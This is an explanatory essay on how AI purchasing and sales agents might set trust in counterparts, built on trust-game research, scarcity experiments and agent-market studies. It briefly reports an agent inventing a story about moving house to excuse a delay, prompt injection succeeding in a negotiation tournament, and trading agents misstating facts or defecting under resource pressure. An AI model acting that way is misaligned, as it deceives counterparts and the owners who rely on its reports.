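# Should AI Agents Base Their Trust in Counterparts on Past Dealings?

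## What it means for one agent to trust another

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision. Some tasks involve a counterpart, which is another party with its own interests, such as a supplier, a buyer or another firm's agent. An agent trusts a counterpart when it accepts a possible loss because it expects the counterpart to act well. The measure of that trust is how much the agent puts at risk, regardless of what it writes in its messages. Some counterparts will fail, by accident or on purpose, and the agent's designer has to decide how much a failure should change what the agent risks next time. Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, mostly with small games played for money.

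Suppose a pump manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 1,000 seals from a supplier's sales agent and pays in advance, but receives only 800, with an invoice for the full 1,000. The sales agent apologises and blames a miscount in the warehouse. For the next order, the supplier again wants payment in advance. The purchasing agent could pay, pay for a smaller batch, ask for an inspection before shipment, or buy elsewhere at a higher price. A miscount would explain the shortage, but it could be explained equally well by a sales agent that promised stock it did not have, or a supplier that deliberately ships too few because most customers don't check.

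### Agents already trade with each other

Several recent experiments have put agents on both sides of a deal, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did so with real goods. In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the office's messaging system without asking their owners for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and afterwards the employees met and handed over the goods.

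Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each participant an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The participants did not notice the difference. They gave the two models' deals almost the same fairness score (4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 is even), and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other preferred what Haiku had got them. This is a problem for any policy that relies on past dealings, because people who cannot tell a poor deal from a fair one will not record it as poor. The experiment provides less evidence about betrayal,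 because the sellers were colleagues who had to face the buyers at the exchange, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially adversarial.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a September 2026 sequel, employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic traced most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their owners rather than to how they traded. A counterpart's agent may therefore serve both sides badly simply because it has misjudged the person it represents. Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

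Simulations offer larger samples, though no goods change hands. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale researchers used 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to examine which one comes out ahead and why. The university's announcement named neither the models nor the winner, so for now the study shows little beyond how much attention such bargaining gets. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is more detailed, covering 9,840 supply-chain negotiations, with 31,592 rounds in total, between nine models from three providers. It varies which side makes the first offer and how patient the two sides are. *PieArena* (2026) gave language agents negotiation cases from business schools, also collected 167 human sessions, and found that the frontier agents performed at the level of MBA students.

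Nearly all of this work measures who gets the better price. The purchasing agent's trouble began after both sides had agreed on one.

### The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma

The standard experiment on this problem is the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995 as the "investment game". Two strangers play it once, anonymously. The trustor has $10 and decides how much of it to send. The experimenter triples that amount and passes it to the trustee, who decides how much to give back. The trustee doesn't have to return anything, so a selfish trustee would keep everything, and a trustor who foresees this would send nothing. Standard game theory predicts this outcome for selfish players, as the review *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) explains.

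In the first treatment of 1995, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, far more than the theory predicted. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so as a group they lost slightly, recovering about 90 cents on the dollar. The researchers then repeated the game with new players who had first read a summary of these results, which contained nothing about the trustees in the new game. The new trustors sent about as much, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46, so trust was now profitable on average.

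Paying in advance for seals has the same structure. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi list four conditions for a trust situation, taken from the sociologist James Coleman: the trustor acts voluntarily; the trustee acts later; the trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the trustor extends it; and abuse leaves the trustor worse off than not trusting would have. They add that trust should increase the total to be shared, since otherwise there is little economic reason to take the risk. Here the gain comes from the supplier's lower price.

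The money a trustor sends in the game can reflect generosity as well as trust. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report an experiment by James Cox that compared the ordinary game with a version in which the recipient could not return any money. Trustors sent $5.97 on average in the first and $3.63 in the second, so up to about three fifths of the apparent trust may have been generosity. An agent spending its owner's money has less reason to be generous, so its transfers should be a clearer measure of trust, unless its training has made it generous too.

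In the trust game only one side is exposed. Two agents that each promise to do half of a job are both exposed, and the usual model for their position is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing the other's choice, and the usual payoffs are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

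A player who defects rather than cooperates earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better in both cases, so two players who each reason this way earn 1 apiece, when they could have earned 3 apiece by cooperating.

Repetition can change that. Let *w* be the probability that, after any given round, the two players meet again. Suppose B cooperates until A first defects, and then defects for good. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *w*). If A defects at once, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when *w* is 1/2 or more. With a 90% chance of another round, A can expect 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting.

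The trust game gives the same threshold. A trustee who returns half of every tripled dollar keeps $1.50 each time, which is worth 1.5/(1 − *w*) in total. One who keeps everything gets $3 once, then nothing if the trustor stops sending money. The two amounts are equal at *w* = 1/2. A supplier that expects many more orders therefore has a reason to count its seals carefully, even if it doesn't care about the customer.

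This argument assumes that there is no known last order. If both sides know which order is the last, the supplier loses nothing by cheating on it. The customer foresees this and will not trust the supplier on that order, whatever happens before. The supplier then has no reason to behave on the second-to-last order either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. The argument also assumes that the customer notices cheating and that nobody makes mistakes. Game theorists use the word *noise* for errors that make a cooperative act fail or look like a defection. Under a rule of permanent punishment, a single miscount ends cooperation for good. Milder rules such as tit for tat, which copies the counterpart's last move, deter cheating less but allow cooperation to resume.

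### The break-even probability

How reliable does a counterpart have to be before the risk is worth taking? Suppose that a trustee is either reliable, and returns half of the tripled sum, or unreliable, and returns nothing. For each dollar sent, a reliable trustee gives back $1.50, a gain of 0.5. An unreliable one costs the trustor the whole dollar. If *p* is the probability that the trustee is reliable, the average result per dollar is

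0.5*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 2/3. That is the break-even probability. In general, if good conduct brings a gain *G* and bad conduct a loss *L*, both relative to not taking the risk, trust pays on average when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If reliable trustees returned two thirds of the tripled sum, it would fall to 1/2. If they returned only a third, the trustor could at best get the money back. In an older trust game by the economist David Kreps, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also describe, the trustor gains $10 if the trustee honours the trust and loses $5 otherwise, so the threshold is 1/3.

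For the seals, the answer depends on which kind of failure the firm has to fear. Suppose the supplier charges $1 a seal and the alternative source charges $1.15. A complete delivery of 1,000 saves the firm $150. If 200 are missing, the firm must buy them elsewhere for $230, and ends up $80 worse off than if it had bought everything from the alternative source. The firm therefore breaks even when the probability of a full delivery is 80/230, or about 35%, so it should keep ordering even if it expects a short delivery more often than not. But if the danger is that the supplier takes the money and sends nothing, the loss is $1,000 and the break-even probability rises to 87%. Including delays and the cost of complaining would raise both figures. A record of short deliveries can justify continued trust when the risk is another shortfall, but it contains little information about whether the supplier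 would one day vanish with a large payment.

People's willingness to trust depends on more than this arithmetic. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used a game in which a trustor could keep a safe $10 or trust a stranger, receiving $15 if the stranger was honest and $8 if not. The break-even probability of honesty is 2/7. They asked people for the lowest probability at which they would trust the stranger, and asked others the same question about a lottery with identical payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that people demanded better odds from a person than from the lottery, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser called betrayal aversion. Whether an agent should share this aversion is an open question. The extra caution costs money in a single dealing, but it might make betrayal less attractive to counterparts who know about it.

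The formula is based on averages, so it does not protect a firm that one bad loss would ruin. It also leaves out future dealings, even though a small risk that loses money on average may still be worth taking for what the firm learns about the counterpart.

### Estimate, decision, response

Saying that a purchasing agent "no longer trusts" a supplier could mean that the agent now expects fewer orders to arrive complete. Trust in this sense is an estimate of reliability, and should be judged only by how closely it matches the supplier's actual rate of complete deliveries.

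The remark could also mean that the agent has stopped paying in advance, which is a decision about whether to take a risk. That decision depends only partly on the agent's estimate of how the counterpart will behave. An agent that puts the chance of good conduct at 60% should accept the risk of a short delivery in the example above but refuse the risk of total loss, even though its estimate is the same in both cases. Experiments with people also show that expectations influence the decision without fully determining it. In work by Ananish Chaudhuri and Lata Gangadharan that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, the more trustors expected to get back, the more they sent beyond what pure generosity would explain. But people in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment treated equal odds differently depending on whether a person or a lottery determined the outcome.

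Or the agent may have demanded a refund, cut the next order or complained to other customers. These are responses to a defection, and unlike an estimate, they are meant to affect the counterpart. *Defection* is any act that benefits a player at a cooperating counterpart's expense, whatever the reason, and *betrayal* is deliberate defection. The purchasing agent could believe the supplier's claim that it miscounted, barely change its estimate, and still claim the refund so that the supplier keeps a reason to count carefully. It could also conclude that the supplier is a cheat and say nothing, because it plans to stop buying from it.

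This distinction matters more with AI counterparts, which fail in ways that have no obvious human motive. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone and whose agent closed the deal at $900, even though nobody had cheated. In Project Deal, an agent excused a slow reply with a story about moving into a new place, although it had no place to move into and nothing to gain from the story. Such lapses should lower estimates of how reliable the agent's statements are, but a penalty might do no good unless it reaches a person who can replace the model or rewrite its instructions.

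### Four answers

An agent could base its trust on past dealings by raising the stakes with counterparts that have delivered and lowering them with those that have not. The break-even probability concerns a particular counterpart, and that counterpart's own past conduct is usually the most direct evidence about it. Repeated dealings also depend on memory to encourage good conduct, since a supplier that knows its customer forgets everything has no future orders to lose. But Project Deal gives some reason to doubt the quality of the record, and agents may not be able to use one well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own.

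A designer might prefer fixed good faith, where the agent pays any supplier in advance up to a set amount, whatever happened last time. A mistake then cannot start a feud, and the agent never loses good partners to groundless suspicion. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, offers some support. It describes a tournament, modeled on Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments of around 1980, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that met in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents got better outcomes, according to *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Aggressive agents reached an impasse more often, though they sometimes got strong terms when they made a deal. However, warmth is a manner of speaking, and an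 agent can be warm without taking the risks that good faith requires. Prompt injection, the planting of text that makes another agent act against its owner's interest, also worked well in the tournament, and an agent with unconditional good faith would be an inviting target for it.

That kind of trick is the best reason to verify everything. On this view, the agent should count the seals, inspect the shipment and check each claim in the same way for everyone, without forming opinions of its counterparts. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source simulation with agents on both sides of the market, found that frontier models did well under ideal conditions but performed worse as the market grew. It also found manipulation and a bias linked to speed. Checking the facts may protect an agent from a manipulative message, whereas a good reputation does not.

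Suppose a check in the trust game reveals in advance whether the trustee will return half. The trustor then sends money only to reliable trustees and earns an average of 0.5*p* per dollar, before the cost of the check. Without the check, sending money earns an average of 1.5*p* − 1. The check is therefore worth at most 1 − *p* per dollar, which is ten cents for a trustee who is 90% reliable and one cent for a trustee who is 99% reliable. Software can bring the cost of many checks below that. It is less clear what check would reveal an intention to cheat on a later, larger order.

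The remaining answer is to rely on contracts and institutions, as people do when they buy from shops whose owners they will never meet. Guarantees, courts and escrow (a third party that holds the payment until the goods arrive) change the stakes, so the agent needs to know less about the counterpart. If a guarantee refunds 80 cents of every lost dollar in the trust game, the loss falls from 1 to 0.2 and the break-even probability from 2/3 to about 29%. Agents might make such arrangements cheaper to use. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to dramatically reduce the costs of doing business in digital markets. But Anthropic concluded from Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist, and added in a later study that present institutions assume oversight at human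 speed. Escrow would help with Friday's order of 200 seals in a way that a lawsuit would not, provided that somebody trustworthy holds the money and somebody counts the seals.

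## How scarcity changes people's willingness to trust

Paying the same supplier in advance can be a sensible risk for a firm with money in the bank but reckless for a firm nearly out of cash. Economists have looked for a similar effect in people who run short of food or money. Some of their best evidence comes from Singida, a dry, poor region of central Tanzania, where farmers get most of their food and income from a harvest in May and June. Few can save or store much, so many eat less in the weeks before the harvest.

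### Before and after the harvest

*The Material Basis of Cooperation* (Agneman, Falco and colleagues, 2023) reports that these farmers trust less in the lean season than after the harvest, and that food scarcity explains the difference. The team's working paper, *Does Scarcity Reduce Cooperation?* (2020), describes a trust game run in early May, before the harvest, and again in mid-July. Each trustor received 4,000 shillings, about a day's minimum wage on a farm, and could send all of it, half or nothing to a trustee. To make the game familiar, the researchers described the transfer as buying seed for a shared farm, where the trustee would sell a crop worth three times the seed and divide the money. The two players never learned each other's identity. The study covers 363 decisions by 310 trustors, 53 of whom played in both seasons.

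Before the harvest, about 7 in 10 households reported going short of food in the past month, compared with 3 in 10 afterwards. Trustors sent an average of 2,802 shillings before the harvest and 3,061 after it, a rise of 9%. The rise was larger among farmers who considered themselves poorer than their neighbours. Still, the season accounts for only about 1% of the variation in what individuals sent.

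Among the people who played twice, the rise was 583 shillings. Comparing each person's two decisions removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as generosity. But by their second decision, these trustors had already played a game in which trust paid off on average, and that experience may account for some of the increase. Without their second decisions, the seasonal difference in the whole sample shrinks to 219 shillings and is only weakly significant.

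Hungry households may differ from well-fed ones in other ways that affect trust, so a simple comparison could mislead. Agneman and colleagues therefore used the harvest as an *instrumental variable*, an outside event that changes the suspected cause and, by assumption, affects the outcome only through that cause. On a scale from 0 (no food shortage in the past month) to 4 (constant shortage), the harvest lowered scarcity by 0.94 points and raised the amount sent by 259 shillings. Dividing 259 by 0.94 gives an estimated drop of 276 shillings for each one-point rise in scarcity. At that rate, going from no shortage to constant shortage would cut the average transfer from 3,209 shillings to 2,105, but this assumes the effect stays linear well beyond the roughly one-point change that the harvest produced.

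The method fails if the harvest changes trust in some other way. The seasonal difference stayed between 212 and 301 shillings in checks for the effects of money, workload, cognitive ability, Ramadan, festivals, worry about Covid-19 and misfortunes such as theft. How often a household had run out of money, as opposed to food, had no clear relation to what its members sent, so the result may not apply to a company with a low bank balance.

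The researchers also told half the trustors that the trustee came from their own village, and the other half that the trustee lived in another part of Tanzania. Scarcity reduced transfers to outsiders by 90 shillings more per step, but the standard error was 121, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides little evidence that scarcity reduces trust in strangers more than trust in fellow villagers.

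Holding money back lowered a trustor's expected earnings in this game. A trustor who kept everything had 4,000 shillings, while one who sent half could expect to end up with 4,922 and one who sent everything could expect 5,931.

### Losing money in the laboratory

Results from laboratory experiments are less consistent. In *Trust and trustworthiness after negative random shocks*, Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara (2021) gave American students 21 experimental dollars each, with each experimental dollar worth 50 cents. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die in front of each trustor and took away 14 experimental dollars if the number was even. Trustors who lost the money sent 60% of their remaining 7, or about 4 experimental dollars. In sessions without a die, trustors with the full 21 sent 53%, or about 11. Those who lost money risked a larger share of what they had, but a smaller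 sum. Trustors who had only 7 from the start sent 64%, so the loss itself seems to have mattered less than being poorer than the trustee.

It is hard to tell whether trust rose or fell in the laboratory, because a trustor with 7 experimental dollars cannot send 11. The Tanzanian experiment avoids this problem because every trustor had 4,000 shillings to play with in both seasons, and only life outside the game changed. The trustees' positions also differed. The trustee in Singida was probably short of food too, while the laboratory trustee kept the full 21 and could afford to be generous. Laboratory trustees returned 49% of the tripled money to trustors who had lost, compared with 32% in the sessions where both players had 21. A trustor who expected this had good reason to send a larger share.

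Aycinena and Blanco (2023) found a similar pattern in an online experiment with over 1,000 Colombians. Trustors who suffered a loss sent a larger share of what they had left, which fits with their expecting more in return. Yet exposure to the economic shock made participants less trusting. Bejarano and colleagues likewise found that trustors who faced the die and kept all their money sent 40% of it, compared with 53% in sessions without a die. They had not predicted this and could only guess at the reason. The prospect of a loss may make people cautious even when the loss does not come.

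In another experiment, the die could hit the trustee instead. Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara (2018), in *Do negative random shocks affect trust and trustworthiness?*, found that trustors sent less to trustees who had lost money by chance, but not to trustees who were poorer from the start. Poorer trustees returned less in both cases. The same researchers later tried good luck, in *When the rich do (not) trust the (newly) rich* (2025). Every trustor had 21 experimental dollars, and in some sessions a die roll could raise the trustee from 7 to 21:

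| Trustee's position | Average sent, out of 21 | Share returned | Trustees returning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 from the start | 11.13 | 32% | 11% |
| 7 from the start, no die | 9.15 | 23% | 22% |
| 7, raised to 21 by the die | 7.80 | 43% | 6% |
| 7, unlucky with the die | 8.42 | 21% | 20% |

Trustors had only the trustee's circumstances to go on, and they sent the least to trustees who had just become richer. Yet those were the only trustees who clearly returned more, on average, than the third that a trustor needs to break even. Bejarano and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that trustors may have felt no need to help someone who had just been lucky.

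The table also shows that trustors sent less to trustees who were poor from the start, a difference that is just statistically significant. The 2018 paper found no such difference, even though the later comparison reuses its data and adds only a few pairs. The evidence that trustors react to bad luck but not to lasting poverty is therefore weak.

### Why a shortage might reduce trust

Someone who is short of food may trust less simply because a loss would hurt more. In their conference poster *The Material Basis for Cooperation*, Agneman, Falco and colleagues (2022) consider their results consistent with the idea that people who dislike losses avoid risky cooperation when close to subsistence.

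A small calculation shows how this could work. Take the trust game with a break-even probability of 0.67, where each dollar sent brings a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 1. If the trustor counts every lost dollar as two, the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.80. Consider a trustor who puts the trustee's reliability at 0.75. With losses at face value, sending a dollar is worth

0.5 × 0.75 − 1 × 0.25 = +0.125.

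With losses counted double, it is worth

0.5 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.125.

The trustor stops sending money, although the estimate is still 0.75. An observer who sees only the transfers might wrongly conclude that the trustor now thinks worse of the trustee.

A hungry trustor might also expect less of other people. *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms* (Bartoš, 2018) partly tests this. It followed 207 farmers in northern Afghanistan from the lean season in April 2013 to the months after the harvest. Some of them played a dictator game, in which one player splits ten units of money with another who has no say. They gave away 3.03 units on average in the lean season and 3.22 in October, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recipients had expected 3.18 and 3.63, which is also not a significant change. The study does not measure trustworthiness directly, because giving money away is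 different from repaying someone who took a risk. But it gives little sign that these farmers expected their neighbours to become selfish when food ran short.

Punishment changed far more. In another version of the game, an onlooker with five units could pay one unit to take three from a player who shared too little, or two to take six. After the harvest, 94% of onlookers punished a player who gave nothing. In the lean season only 62% did, perhaps because they could not tell a selfish player from a needy one. Farmers who foresaw this leniency would have a reason to trust less, even if they thought no worse of anyone's character. Yet the players with money to divide took little advantage of it, giving 2.87 units in the lean season and 3.10 after the harvest when an onlooker was present.

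Laboratory experiments give better evidence that need tempts trustees to keep more. When Bejarano and colleagues compared good luck with bad, trustees who had lost money on a die roll returned only 18% of what they received, and a third returned nothing. However, these trustees faced a richer trustor and may have felt entitled to keep more, which is harder to justify when everyone is short of money. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) found that desperation also increased stealing in small experimental societies.

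The Tanzanian experiment cannot settle which explanation is right, because Agneman and colleagues do not compare trustees' returns between seasons or report what trustors expected to get back. The most plausible seems to be that scarcity makes a loss more harmful, partly because expectations changed so little in Afghanistan. But scarcity does not make people more averse to every kind of loss. In *Poor and rational*, researchers gave Zambian farmers household items at random and let them swap these for others of similar value. People tend to hold on to what they have, which economists often attribute to loss aversion. Over 5,842 trading decisions, the farmers were less reluctant to swap when they were under more financial pressure, whereas a general increase in loss aversion should have made them more reluctant. A bad swap of household items is unlikely to leave anyone hungry, though, so scarcity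 could still make people more averse to losses that threaten their family's food.

### Agents that run short

Most of these games were single dealings between anonymous partners. They show how much people risk on a stranger when food or money is short, but not how a hungry farmer would revise an opinion of a trader who failed once after delivering nine times.

Simulations with language-model agents combine scarcity with repeated dealings, but they mostly measure how the agents behave rather than whom they trust. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between trading agents and found that the odds of an agent sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its inventory was in the lowest quarter for its run. When other language models judged the messages, the ratio fell to 1.36 or 1.31, and chance could explain either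 result. The agents may have misstated facts to obtain goods or skipped checks under pressure. Either way, a purchasing agent has reason to be wary, because a sales agent low on seals may promise stock it does not have.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied the number of turns agents had to complete their owners' tasks. With 15 turns, agents did favours for other agents at a rate of 86%. The rate fell to 43% with 8 turns and to zero with 4, although the agents still succeeded at 98% of their own tasks. Explicitly instructing agents to help where possible raised the four-turn rate to 87%, so they had been able to help even with that limit. This suggests that instructions can override some effects of scarcity, although doing a favour is not the same as taking a risk on someone. A counterpart that suddenly stops helping may be short of resources rather than acting out of ill will.

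Other simulations had mixed results. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) cites work by Backmann and colleagues in which agents defaulted to defection under survival pressure. *The Energy Society* (2026) cut the jobs available to its agents from 12 to 6 per round. Agents built on larger models then stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small models still lasted throughout. In the cooperative version, two agents earned more for the energy they spent than they had when jobs were plentiful, possibly because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to find. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) had agents draw repeatedly on a shared resource in harsh and rich environments. In the rich one, groups of smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and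 starved. Survival times are weak evidence of how an agent under pressure would judge one counterpart's record.

### Smaller stakes with the same estimate

A purchasing agent learns nothing new about a supplier when its own firm runs short of cash. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the supplier will deliver and a 10% chance that it will take the money and send nothing. As before, an advance order of 1,000 seals saves the firm $150 if the supplier delivers and loses $1,000 if it doesn't. The order is worth 0.9 × $150 − 0.1 × $1,000, or $35 on average.

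Now suppose the firm can lose only $300 before it has to borrow to pay wages, and that each dollar of loss beyond that costs it $2. The $1,000 loss then counts as 300 + 2 × 700, or $1,700, and the same order is worth minus $35 on average. An advance order of 300 seals still makes sense. It saves $45 or loses $300, for an average gain of $10.50, and the firm can buy the other 700 elsewhere. A designer can handle this by storing the estimate of the supplier's reliability separately from the firm's tolerance for loss, so that the owner can update the tolerance when the firm's finances change.

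An agent that mixed the two might instead lower its estimate of the supplier's reliability to 85% to justify refusing the large order. It would then refuse the small order too, because at 85% that order would lose $6.75 on average. Once the firm had money again, the agent would still refuse the order for 1,000 seals, which at 85% would lose $22.50 on average, even though the supplier had done nothing to justify the lower estimate.

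## How people respond to betrayal and what restores trust

The farmers in Singida sent money to partners they would never knowingly meet again. But a purchasing agent may order from the same supplier fifty times, and it can use each delivery to help predict the next. Psychologists study this kind of learning with the repeated trust game, in which the same trustor and trustee play several rounds and the trustor sees what the trustee returns.

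### Learning from what a partner returns

Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, combined 68 such studies with 8,285 participants. For each group of trustors, they compared the amount sent in the first round with the amount sent to the same partner in the last, which gave them 404 measurements of how far trust had risen or fallen. They then tested possible explanations for the differences, including the trustors' age, gender and continent, the number of rounds, and whether the game paid real money. The trustee's reciprocation rate, the average share of the multiplied money that the trustee returned, mattered far more than anything else. The only other clear effect was that trust grew less in games between two live players than against a programmed partner, probably because people send less when they know the end is near.

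The reciprocation rate has a coefficient, β, of 3.0. Duncan and colleagues expressed every change in trust in standard deviations, which describe how widely the amounts sent vary among trustors. A β of 3.0 means that the change in trust would be three standard deviations higher for a trustee who returned everything than for one who returned nothing. Real trustees differ by much less, and each difference of ten percentage points corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is $3, and one trustee returns 50% of the multiplied money while another returns 20%. The change in the amount sent between the first round and the last should then be about $2.70 higher for the first trustee than for the second.

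In a simpler model that covers all 404 measurements, trust stays level at a reciprocation rate of about 42% when trustors had heard nothing good or bad about their partner. A trustor whose money is tripled breaks even at 33%, so people seem to want somewhat more than their stake back to keep sending as much. The comparison is rough because the studies used different multipliers and the last rounds of live games lower the average.

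In 13 studies, researchers gave trustors information beforehand about the partner's character or honesty, for example a short story about something the partner had done. After bad information, the effect of the reciprocation rate was only about a third as large as for a neutral partner. Trustors with a low opinion of someone may risk too little to find out that they are wrong. But nearly all the trustees in these studies returned half the money or less, so their conduct may have confirmed what the trustors had heard. The partner's nationality, ethnicity or political group made no clear difference to how much trustors learned. The weaker learning after bad information did not show up when Duncan and colleagues pooled all kinds of prior information.

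Duncan and colleagues obtained usable data for only 83 of the 148 qualifying articles, and one of their tests pointed to possible publication bias. An effect this large would probably remain despite both problems. But their method ignores the order of events. A trustee who cheats twice and then reforms can have the same reciprocation rate as one who behaves well and then cheats twice, yet people treat the two differently.

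### The extra price of trusting a person

The evidence for betrayal aversion, the demand for better odds from a person than from a lottery, depends on how Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured it. In their 2004 game, each trustor could take a safe $10 or gamble on a trustee, receiving $15 if the trustee was honest and $8 if not. Trustors stated their *minimum acceptable probability*, the lowest share of honest trustees at which they would gamble, and trustees wrote down what they would do. The experimenters then calculated the actual share of honest trustees. Trustors whose minimum was at or below that share gambled on their assigned trustee, and the rest kept the $10.

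The procedure rewards honest answers. A trustor who would accept 50% gains nothing by writing 70%, because the number has no effect on how many trustees are honest. If the share of honest trustees turned out to be 60%, the trustor would miss a gamble worth taking. In theory, the answer should also not depend on how honest the trustor thinks people are.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) used the same method in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and added the earlier American results, for a total of 833 participants. One group faced a trustee, another faced a lottery with the same payoffs for themselves and a passive second player, and a third faced the lottery without a second player. On average, participants required a 55% chance of the good outcome to gamble on a trustee, 40% for the lottery with a second player and 45% for the lottery without one. The gamble is worth taking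 on average when that chance is above 29%, so all three groups wanted a margin for risk.

Both players' payoffs were the same in the game with a trustee and the lottery with a second player, so Bohnet and colleagues attribute the 15-point gap between the two games to betrayal aversion. The gap was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey and 11 in Switzerland. The gaps of 9 points in China and 8 in Brazil could be due to chance.

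Their model also shows how much the betrayal itself would have to hurt. Let receiving $15 be worth 1 and receiving $8 be worth 0. A person who demands 40% from the lottery then values the safe $10 at 0.40. If betrayal carries an extra cost *b*, and the same person is indifferent when 55% of trustees are honest, then

0.55 × 1 − 0.45*b* = 0.40,

and *b* is about 0.33. Being cheated would add a cost equal to a third of the whole difference between the best and the worst outcome, on top of the lost money.

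### Is betrayal aversion real?

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) argue in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that the method does not isolate betrayal. People have to name their number before they learn the share of honest trustees, so they face a gamble with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity. A consistent person would consider each possible share separately and decide whether it was good enough. Real people are more likely to see one vague gamble, so their answers can depend on their guesses about the odds and their feelings about not knowing them. The lottery's odds were also unknown, but people may feel differently about odds sealed in an envelope than about odds that depend on a roomful of strangers. Li and colleagues show with numerical examples that this could produce the 2004 and 2008 results without any dislike of betrayal.

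They then ran an experiment with 248 students in Rotterdam. One group bet on the hidden mark on a card, another on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and a third on which of three ways a partner would divide money in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered equally attractive. Students mildly disliked unknown odds when they bet on the card, but not when they bet on a person, whether that person was choosing a snack or dividing money. When betrayal was possible, however, they responded less to differences in likelihood, as if all the odds were closer to even. This suggests people would rather bet on a card when a good outcome is likely and on a person when it is unlikely.

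These bets differ from ordinary trust because a student could win €15 by correctly betting that the partner would be selfish, and it is hard to feel betrayed by a partner whose selfishness earned you money.

*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) compared actual trust decisions with lotteries in two studies with 841 participants. The researchers made sure that participants considered a good outcome equally likely whether they risked money on a person or on a lottery. Participants took the risk more readily with a person, the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people trust others even when they are sceptical because they feel uneasy about signalling distrust.

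A team at Sun Yat-sen University defends the older view in *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*. Its 49 participants could keep a small sum or risk it for a chance to double it, losing half if the gamble failed. Chance decided the outcome in one task and a partner decided it in the other, and participants were shown the odds in both. They took fewer risks with a partner. In the team's model, which had separate terms for lost money and betrayal, the betrayal term reduced cooperation more. But reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out that this term appeared to be zero for about half the participants. It could also reflect resentment of the partner's gain, because the task decided by chance had no second player. The team has agreed to make more cautious claims.

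The evidence is divided, and the aversion seems to depend on how researchers ask about it. A designer should not treat it as a settled fact about people, let alone as a requirement for good judgment.

### Why a dislike of betrayal might pay

Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser varied whether trustors could find out what their own partners had done (*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, 2011). In their game, the trustor could split $10 evenly with the trustee or trust the trustee with $30. The trustee then either shared the $30 equally or kept $28 and left the trustor $2. In the ordinary version, 65% of trustors trusted. In another version, the experimenters hid each partner's decision by paying the trustor according to a random draw from all the trustees' decisions. The odds were the same, but 92% trusted. This is some of the best evidence that people want to avoid knowing that someone betrayed them.

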